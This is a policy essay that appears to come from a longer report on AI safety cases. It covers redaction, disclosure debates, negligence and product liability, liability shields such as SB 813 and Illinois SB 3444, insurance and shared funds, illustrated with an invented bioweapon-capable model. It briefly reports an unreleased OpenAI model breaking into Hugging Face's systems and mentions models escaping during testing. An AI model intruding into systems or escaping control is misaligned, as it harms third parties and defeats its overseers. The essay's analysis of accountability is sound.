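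### One version for reviewers and another for the public

A developer can't publish everything that supports its argument. For example, in the rewritten claim for version 2, the list of the 15 answers a novice would need is a guide to the hardest steps in making a weapon. The public version can state the number of answers without listing them.

But the claim depends on that list. If a novice needed only four answers, the work would take 240 hours rather than 900. That is below the 300-hour limit, so the claim would fail. The developer can partly solve this by giving the full version to a qualified reviewer and publishing the reviewer's opinion of the number. The claim structure also shows readers which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see, whereas readers of an ordinary system card may not be able to tell whether a redaction hides a trivial detail or the whole basis for release.

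California and New York allow a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the original for five years. Neither state requires the developer to show the full text to an independent expert.

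Anthropic has used two versions since its first attempt. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company removed text that would help people misuse its models, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR and an internal stress-testing team saw all the removed text and commented on whether removing it was appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic adds that METR could request information directly from many parts of the company.

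In 2025, Anthropic also let its wider technical staff see the removed text. Its current policy requires that at least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason for it. Outsiders who conduct a full review also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to the reviewers' disagreements with the company. In the public version of the February report, Anthropic withheld one appendix entirely, including its title.

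Readers cannot use redaction marks to spot something the developer never included. For example, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main dangers. More seriously, the February report leaves out the contractor platforms, where The Next Web reports that the filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Even readers of the unredacted February report would have missed this.

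### Whether disclosure should come first

Some researchers think governments should first make companies disclose what they know, and only later demand full safety cases. An informal survey of the field collected the main arguments. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of two of the papers on safety cases discussed earlier, prefers risk reports for the near future. He argues that safety cases take more work and would restrict development more tightly, which makes them harder to pass into law. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will be able to make strong cases for very dangerous systems within the next few years, or that they would slow down voluntarily if they couldn't. Because experts disagree so much about the risks, he thinks it would be more useful to collect evidence that all of them can use.

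An anonymous expert took the opposite view, arguing that developers should have to explain why they think each model is safe enough, because they want to release models that may be unsafe.

The survey is more useful for learning the arguments than for estimating how many people hold them. Only Clymer and the anonymous expert appear to have answered by email, and the author took the other views from published work.

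The contractor episode supports putting disclosure first. Anthropic's February argument about its filters could have been logical and still misleading, because it lacked a crucial fact that more structure would not have supplied. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but now values them, largely because Anthropic reveals things it did not have to.

But facts are hard to judge without an argument. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning about automated research because the company had written it down. Mowshowitz could compare the 141,006 cases of internet access with a specific claim about monitoring, without which the number would have been alarming but hard to interpret.

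The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Clymer's main objection, and much of Greenblatt's, is to making release depend on a successful safety case. A company can publish an argument without that condition, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. A state could therefore add the EU's two requirements to its existing reports: the developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. This would not address Greenblatt's concern that people who write arguments for safety start to reason like advocates. Anthropic's policy offers a modest remedy by committing the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk as well.

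Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", noting that several companies had already reported higher biological risks from their models or found people using them for cyberattacks. A developer can publish an honest account of a serious danger, comply with SB 53 and release the model the same day. If the developer also had to publish its safety reasoning, a bad decision would be easier to criticise, but nobody would gain the power to stop it.

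## Safety cases as evidence in negligence and product liability

A court usually gets involved only after a model has hurt someone, which is too late to stop the release. But it can still order the developer to pay damages and to hand over documents that transparency laws leave private. If those documents include a safety case, both the plaintiff and the developer will want to use it.

### A claim against the invented developer

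Suppose a novice uses version 2, the invented model that crossed the threshold for biological weapons, to make a pathogen. The people who fall ill sue the developer for negligence in an American court. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their illness, and that they suffered a kind of damage the law compensates.

The developer might dispute that it owed the victims a duty, because they never used version 2 and a criminal attacked them. Courts give a lot of weight to whether the harm was foreseeable, and the safety case helps the victims show that it was, since its stated objective concerns exactly this kind of attack. The developer would gain little by arguing that nobody can predict what a language model will write, because a safety case is largely a record of known kinds of failure. The Brighter Side News' *New legal framework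 determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* reports the view of Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, that failing to predict every output does not erase responsibility for known kinds of failure.

Leaving a danger out of the safety case would not protect the developer, because negligence also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have found. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, a pattern of "strategic overlooking" in the Japanese nuclear industry let critical safety problems persist despite formal compliance.

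To show breach, claimants normally point to a particular precaution that the developer could have taken and didn't. The safety case may describe one. For example, it may record that staff considered checking the identity of everyone who asked advanced biology questions, estimated the cost and decided against it. If they had good evidence that the other safeguards already stopped nearly all attempts at misuse, the record helps the defence, because it shows that they took the problem seriously before anyone was hurt. If they were worried about losing customers, the claimants' lawyer will use the record as evidence of breach.

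The supporting evidence in a safety case is also useful to a claimant. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case that includes the names of the experts the developer consulted, the script for its tests, the outside red team's report and the developer's confidence in each claim. A claimant could use these to work out whom to question and which claims the developer had doubted.

To prove causation, the victims usually have to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented their harm. If identity checks would have stopped 90 per cent of such attempts, there is a 90 per cent chance that they would have stopped this one. If they would have stopped only 40 per cent, the claim will probably fail, even if the developer was careless to leave them out. The figure would come from the part of the safety case on how well each safeguard works.

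The developer could also return to the argument from marginal risk, that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. Suppose the rival's safeguards block 90 per cent of attempts, as in the earlier example, and fail independently. The chance that the checks would have prevented the attack then falls from 90 to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), still well above half. The argument would be much stronger if the rival had hardly any safeguards.

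The safety case is least useful for proving damage, which victims show with evidence such as medical records. American negligence law generally provides compensation for death, injury and damaged property, but often not for purely financial losses, such as those of a restaurant that closes during an outbreak. The developer would therefore escape liability for much of the cost of a catastrophe, even if it could afford to pay.

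### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Since a safeguard rarely removes a risk completely, the comparison for AI is with the reduction in risk. Leaving the safeguard out is negligent if:

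Yearly cost of safeguard < (yearly risk without it − yearly risk with it) × loss

Take a possible loss of $100 billion and a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and cuts the risk by nine tenths.

| Yearly risk without the safeguard | Yearly risk with it | Expected harm prevented each year | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $90 million | Yes |
| About 1 in 1,800 | About 1 in 18,000 | $50 million | Break-even |
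| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $9 million | No |

The safeguard, its price and the possible disaster are the same in every row, so the risk estimate determines the result. The estimate for version 2 depended heavily on expert surveys, and two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

The claimants may not have to show that the developer's estimate was wrong. Suppose the developer estimated in its safety case that the risk without the safeguard was 1 in 10,000, which would justify leaving the safeguard out. A reasonable reader, however, would have seen a 5 per cent chance that the argument was mistaken and the risk was 1 in 100. The average risk is then (0.95 × 1/10,000) + (0.05 × 1/100), or about 1 in 1,700. At that level the safeguard prevents about $54 million of expected harm a year, and leaving it out is negligent. A critical outside review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's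 staff survey, would be good evidence that the developer should have allowed for this kind of error.

The relevant estimate is the one a reasonable developer would have made at the time of the decision. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may struggle to believe it ever looked unlikely. A dated safety case, with its evidence attached, gives the developer some protection against being judged in hindsight.

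The formula can also permit a risk that is unacceptable under the developer's own safety case. With the weaker safeguards in the earlier example, version 2 had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, far above the developer's limit. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 billion, but the expected harm would be only $1 million a year. Under the formula, the developer could then refuse to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Withholding the model also counts as a precaution, but its cost includes the lost benefits of release, which for a successful product would be far more than $1 million.

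In real trials, judges mostly ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them an equation. The main factors are still the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of avoiding it. A jury might well be appalled by a company that put a price on 1,000 deaths and then chose to save $2 million.

### Industry custom and the developer's own rules

A developer might defend itself by showing that its competitors left out the same safeguard. Following custom is evidence of care but not proof of it, because a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost because the tugboat lacked one.

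For frontier AI, industry custom is also a weak guide because so little of it exists. Companies' safety policies scored poorly in the review by Stelling and colleagues, so matching the typical policy would be weak evidence that a developer took reasonable care.

Falling below industry custom can count against a developer, and that custom may be changing. Google's framework requires safety cases for some models, and OpenAI had introduced them by November 2026. If the other leading companies did the same, a developer that released a dangerous model without a safety case would have to explain why.

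A voluntary standard can matter in court even if no regulator enforces it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, "already carry legal force" because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. This slightly overstates their effect, since a court can consider a standard and still find that it required too little or too much.

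American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules, but they generally don't treat those rules as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for setting themselves stricter rules than the law does. If Google released a model past a critical capability level without the safety case its framework requires, that would be damaging evidence, though claimants would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Evidence that a company followed its own policy is less persuasive, because the company chose the rules. Anthropic's move from commitments to industry-wide recommendations in February 2026 may have left future claimants with fewer broken commitments to cite.

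Claimants have already used a developer's published rules against it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued for negligence and defective design. Their amended complaint cites changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to argue that the company had weakened its protections on self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. The Model Spec sets out intended behaviour but doesn't argue that the product is safe, so it is not a safety case. A safety case would also have shown the parents what evidence the company thought it had that the product was safe.

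Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) note in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that courts are hearing defamation and wrongful-death claims against AI companies, and that one case has ended in a settlement. Settlements compensate people but leave no ruling on what reasonable care requires, so developers could settle cases for years before a judge has to decide how good a safety argument must be.

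### Liability without fault

Even an excellent safety case is no defence under strict liability, but the developer can still use it to work out which precautions are worth paying for. The earlier figures show the difference, assuming that courts estimate the risks correctly and that the developer can pay.

| Yearly risk without the safeguard | Developer's cheapest choice | Its expected yearly cost under negligence | Its expected yearly cost under strict liability |
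|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Add the safeguard | $50 million | $60 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Leave it out | Nothing | $10 million |

The developer makes the same choice under either rule, but in both rows $10 million of expected harm remains each year. Victims bear that harm under negligence, while strict liability shifts it to the developer, who then has a reason to look for cheaper safeguards or to release the model to fewer people.

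Under strict liability, a low risk estimate also no longer protects the developer from paying damages. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000, but a court accepts the safety case's estimate of 1 in 10,000 as reasonable. Under negligence, the developer can leave out the safeguard, save $50 million a year and owe nothing after a disaster. Under strict liability, it must pay for the disaster whatever its estimate was, so leaving out the safeguard raises its expected yearly cost from $60 million to $100 million. Its staff may still want a low estimate to get a release approved.

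The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model state law that would apply strict liability to frontier developers. It argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Victims could still bring negligence claims as well, and a safety case would remain relevant to those. One objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but collect only part of its benefit to society, and so might withhold a model that does more good than harm.

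American product liability falls somewhere between the two rules. In many states, someone who claims that a design is defective must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, even though people often call product liability strict. This requirement involves much of the Hand comparison, and the safeguards that a developer considered and rejected in its safety case are obvious candidates for the alternative. A claim for failure to warn depends on what the maker knew or should have known. A developer that recorded a serious weakness in its private safety case but left it out of its public report would be vulnerable to such a claim.

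It is less clear when American courts will treat an AI system as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Several proposals would settle the matter by statute:

- The AI LEAD Act would let public officials and private claimants sue over defective design and failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
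- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that claimants would not need to prove a reasonable alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
- A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would make frontier models products and their developers manufacturers, except where someone else had substantially altered the model.

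### The European Union's new rules

The EU is about to apply liability without fault to AI across all its member states. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products "regardless of fault" (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national laws. The original text said "after" 9 December, but a correction changed this to after 8 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes.

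Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring them under the new ones. This could matter a lot for AI developers, who update their models constantly. A developer that wrote a new safety case because an update had changed the model's risks would have difficulty arguing in court that the update was minor.

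Under strict product liability, claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The safety case may therefore be evidence of what the product could do and what its maker led people to expect, rather than of the maker's care. If the developer of version 2 had published a claim that almost no novice could get dangerous help from the model, a court might hold the model to that standard.

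The directive also makes a safety case easier to obtain. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, defendants must hand over relevant evidence once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

Courts must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it because the technology is so complex. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that the defendant may then try to rebut the presumption. A clear safety case could help a developer argue that the claimant has what they need to prove the claim without the presumption, or provide evidence for the rebuttal. Thousands of pages of unorganised test results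 would do neither very well. Most countries are staying close to the directive's text, but the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reports differences emerging over what counts as an excessive difficulty.

Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A safety case can defeat this defence, because a developer that described a weakness before release cannot easily argue that nobody could have discovered it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that draft national laws differ on the defence and on how much defendants must disclose, so the same safety case may be more useful to claimants in one country than in another.

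However, the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as covering damage to natural persons, meaning people, not companies. A business that lost money after an AI model broke into its servers would have to rely on another law, often one that requires proof of fault.

A second directive, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped with such claims. It contained common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025, so national law still determines whether a claimant who has to prove fault can obtain a developer's safety case, and what happens if the developer refuses.

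### Two proposals in Congress

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand evidence that companies had taken reasonable steps and send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

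A safety case would be a natural way to answer such a demand. But under the terms Reuters reported, the evidence goes to an official before any harm occurs, and Reuters mentions no new right for victims to sue. Part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, possibly including help with biological weapons. Negligence is mostly state law, so victims could be worse off if the final wording covered ordinary lawsuits as well as state regulation.

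*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text by 14 September. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the Senate bill was not among them.

One of the three is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a House proposal from two Democrats and a Republican, who released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but does not mention lawsuits by victims. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also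 hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

That would seem to cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. It fits the attack with version 2 less well, because a person chose the harm and the model did what he asked. For the developer of version 2, the main legal risk might still be an ordinary negligence claim.

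Hashim and colleagues do not mention whether a developer that had taken reasonable care would escape liability. If it would, a safety case showing why staff expected the model to stay within its limits could be central to its defence. If liability is strict, the safety case could help the developer prevent an accident but would not be a defence if one happened.

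## Liability shields and insurance that depend on a safety case

A developer with a careful safety case may still wait years for a court to decide whether it took enough care. To give developers more certainty, some lawmakers and researchers have proposed safe harbours, which are rules that reduce or remove a developer's liability for later harm if it has already met a standard or satisfied an approved reviewer.

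### Immunity, presumptions and caps

Suppose an approved reviewer accepts the developer's safety case for version 2 before release. A novice then uses version 2 to start an outbreak that kills 1,000 people, and a court values the loss at $10 billion.

| Protection | What the victims have to show | What the developer owes if they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer was negligent | $10 billion |
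| Full immunity | An exception applies, such as recklessness | $10 billion |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The developer was negligent despite the reviewer's approval | $10 billion |
| Damages capped at $1 billion | The developer was negligent | $1 billion, or $1 million for each death |

The presumption may protect defendants less than it seems to, because victims who sue for negligence already have to prove it. If any credible contrary evidence can overcome the presumption, a memo showing that staff rejected identity checks for fear of losing customers might be enough, and the trial would then go on as usual. A presumption that only very strong evidence could overcome would defeat many more claims.

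When a developer has immunity with exceptions, such as one for recklessness, a lawsuit against it depends on whether an exception applies. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The best record of what the developer knew may be its own safety case, so a developer that can get immunity by publishing a short summary has a reason not to write anything longer. Lawmakers could avoid this by making a full safety case a condition of immunity.

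### Ball's private certifiers

The most developed version of the bargain comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside appointees. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose one of the bodies or stay out of the scheme.
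3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. Victims cannot sue a certified developer in tort (the area of law that includes negligence) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

A developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier withdraws the certificate. The commission can revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer that certifier approved then loses its protection too.

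The shield would cover the attack with version 2 because a customer misused the model. It would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because Ball would keep companies liable for models that escape during their own testing or internal use. He would also leave consumer protection and civil rights law unchanged.

Ball compares AI to other basic technologies, such as electricity. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses electricity. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable, and that juries with no expertise would end up setting the first real safety standards. The comparison is weak for version 2 because its developer has tested how much the model helps novices make weapons and can filter their requests, whereas a power company has no comparable way to spot a dangerous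 customer.

The proposal doesn't require a safety case. One certifier could demand a full argument and another a checklist, and both certificates would give the same protection. Ball also wants to certify companies rather than models, because developers update their models almost weekly. The developer of version 2 could therefore release version 3 without writing a new case unless its certifier asked for one.

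Ball offers some weaker versions of the shield. It could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Lawmakers could also replace the shield with this presumption for every claim, though Ball expects that some developers would then choose not to join.

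### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's Senate Bill 813 at first closely resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the state attorney general would have approved private certifiers. If a model was certified at the time of an injury, the defendant would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

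This went further than Ball's shield, since it protected reckless developers and the companies that used their models. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption would protect only developers, and certificates would cover particular models and applications rather than companies. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the duties of the certifiers, by then called independent verification organisations, but no legal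 protection for the companies they certify.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the provision's exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

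That probably changes little, since courts could already take such standards into account, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed the original bill. An audit could also help the victims, because a companion law, AB 1405, requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit and the measures needed to fix any deficiencies.

The June 2026 draft of SB 813 came closest to requiring a reasoned case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the most qualified reviewers would have had to be able to verify that a model's risk was, and would remain, appropriate given its purpose, its likely misuses and the severity of possible harm. They would probably have needed something like a safety case to do so. Under the signed law, a covered audit assesses only the internal controls a company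 needs to comply with state law. Verifiers must show expertise in assessing risk, but developers do not have to argue that the risk is acceptable.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 tied liability protection to publishing safety documents and did not require a reviewer. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer also had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, and publish a transparency report with the model.

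The protocol had to give only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests, thresholds and safeguards. The report had to summarise the test results and what the developer had done about any risks. It could have repeated the line in version 2's system card about blocking 99 per cent of harmful requests, without explaining why 99 per cent was enough. The developer could redact trade secrets, and could skip both documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

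A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety and security requirements. This would move it towards making a reasoned case, since signatories of the EU's code have to justify why they consider a model's risk acceptable. But it could also qualify through a testing agreement with a federal agency, or simply by publishing the two summaries.

The Illinois shield covered only harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal for a person. If an attack with version 2 harmed 60 people, they could sue for negligence, but if it killed 1,000, their families could not. Ball's threshold variant instead withdraws protection as the harm grows. The Illinois approach makes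 some sense if the aim is to save AI companies from bankruptcy, but it removes liability for the disasters that safety cases are most needed to prevent.

The bill stalled. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. The legislature instead passed SB 315, the law with yearly audits, which OpenAI also supported. Greenberg Traurig notes that only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, so it gives victims no new right to sue.

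### Lenient certifiers and unpaid victims

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself, and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Ball responds that the shared penalty gives a careful developer good reason to avoid a lax certifier, because the developer could lose its own protection if another client caused a disaster. This threat is less convincing if one certifier covers most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence and expose all the leading companies to lawsuits at once.

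California has tried more direct remedies. SB 813, as signed, lets a verifier charge a market fee, but the fee cannot depend on its findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel went further in November 2026 and suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. A METR employee had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Assigning auditors would weaken that pressure, but it would also end the competition between certifiers that Ball considers essential for finding better methods.

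Another objection is that a protected developer has little reason to do more than its certificate requires. The committee feared a "check-the-box" approach, and added that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, since they could be liable only for dangers they knew about. Supporters reply that private experts can raise standards faster than a legislature can, and Ball wants those standards to require more care than developers take now. Requiring an up-to-date safety case for each model would help, but the developer would still have no financial reason to buy a safeguard its certifier had not asked for.

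The objection about victims is harder to answer. The committee complained that immunity makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. Ball notes that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund, but his outline for AI does not include one, so the victims of version 2 would lose an inefficient source of compensation and get nothing in its place.

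A liability shield also gives developers an incentive to accept outside review. If a law makes review compulsory, as Illinois has done, legislators no longer need to offer that incentive.

### How an insurer could use a safety case

An insurer that has promised to pay for a disaster has a stronger reason than a certifier to doubt a weak safety case. Suppose the developer of version 2 wants $1 billion of cover and argues that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. If the underwriter, who sets the price, fully believes this, the expected payout is $100,000 a year. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the real risk is 1 in 100, the expected payout is about $595,000. If a good outside review reduced her doubt to 1 per cent, the expected payout would fall to about $199,000. The review would save the developer almost $400,000 a year, before the insurer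 added its costs and profit.

The insurer could also copy the limits of the safety case into the policy. For the rewritten claim about version 2, it could cover the same six months, exclude copies that run without filters and require the developer to report if the red team began getting a dangerous answer in less than 20 hours on average. If the developer had hidden a bad test result, the insurer might refuse to pay. Refusing to pay in such cases encourages honesty but can leave victims with nothing. Many countries deal with the same problem in compulsory motor insurance by making the insurer pay the victim and letting it recover the money from the driver.

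Insurers prefer to estimate prices from many small, independent claims. A frontier model has almost no record of catastrophes, and one fault can affect all its users at once. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford cover or could not get it.

Insurance for AI risks was patchy by the start of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Specialists such as Armilla and Munich Re sold cover for AI systems that make mistakes or perform worse than promised. This cover is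 useful for problems such as a faulty chatbot but has little relevance to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion disaster.

### When the loss is bigger than the company

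Liability works as an incentive only up to the amount a developer can pay. Each year, the safeguard described earlier costs $50 million and prevents $90 million of expected harm by cutting the yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the developer is strictly liable but has only $20 billion of assets, a disaster would bankrupt it and leave the victims or the taxpayer to bear the other $80 billion.

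| Most the developer can lose | Its yearly gain from the safeguard | Worth $50 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $90 million | Yes |
| $20 billion, all its assets | $18 million | No |
| $1 billion, under a cap | $0.9 million | No |
| Nothing, under full immunity | Nothing | No |

The developer would need about $56 billion at stake before the safeguard paid for itself. Even an honest safety case would not change this, because the developer could agree with every number in it and still save money by leaving the safeguard out. Managers may also care about their reputations and the people who might die.

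The same limit makes it hard to attract developers with a shield. If a certifier insisted on the safeguard, the developer would pay $50 million a year to avoid expected damages of $20 million (1/1,000 × $20 billion). It would join only if the certificate brought another $30 million in benefits, perhaps by preventing smaller lawsuits or reassuring customers. Ball thinks the effect on reputation could be large.

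Ordinary insurance does not close the gap either. With $1 billion of cover, the safeguard cuts the expected payout by only $0.9 million a year, so an insurer could not offer a discount anywhere near $50 million.

### Compulsory insurance and shared funds

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which still applies. The owner of each large American reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The industry's liability is capped at the total of these two layers, about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses. In a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that the operator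 was negligent.

Reactor owners therefore got a cap on liability, while victims got guaranteed money and an easier claim. SB 3444 would have given AI developers stronger protection than a cap without providing anything for victims.

The American system has never faced an accident that needed the second layer. When the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in 2011, the plant's owner, Tepco, had unlimited liability but was required to have only 120 billion yen of financial cover. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to create a special body to keep the payments going.

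Some legal scholars want to adapt these rules for AI. In 2024, Gabriel Weil proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with a minimum that rises as their models gain dangerous capabilities. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues for rules closer to those for nuclear power, with strict but limited liability for catastrophes, concentrated on the developer and backed by compulsory insurance. A safety case could help set the required amount of insurance, but this would give developers another reason to understate the risk.

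A shared fund could also restore some of the missing incentive. Suppose five other developers each had to pay up to $8 billion if version 2 caused a disaster that its own developer could not afford. The $50 million safeguard would together save those five $36 million a year in expected payments (0.0009 × $40 billion). With the developer's own $18 million, the gain would be $54 million, slightly more than the safeguard costs. The victims of a $100 billion disaster would receive $60 billion instead of $20 billion.

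The rivals would need the power to insist on the safeguard and enough access to the safety case to know it was missing. Ball warns that AI companies which share safety information directly may break antitrust law, so they need an intermediary. American nuclear operators created one in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants and rates them, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. AI developers would find this harder to copy, because the nuclear fund spreads losses over more than 90 reactors, most of whose owners do not compete to build a better one, whereas a handful of AI companies would be paying for the accidents of their direct competitors.

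## Licences that depend on a safety case in nuclear power and offshore oil

An insurer or a court can make a disaster expensive for the company that causes it, but a licensing authority can stop the company from going ahead. British regulators have this power over nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas platforms, where operators have to argue that their plans are safe before they can carry them out.

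### Permission in stages

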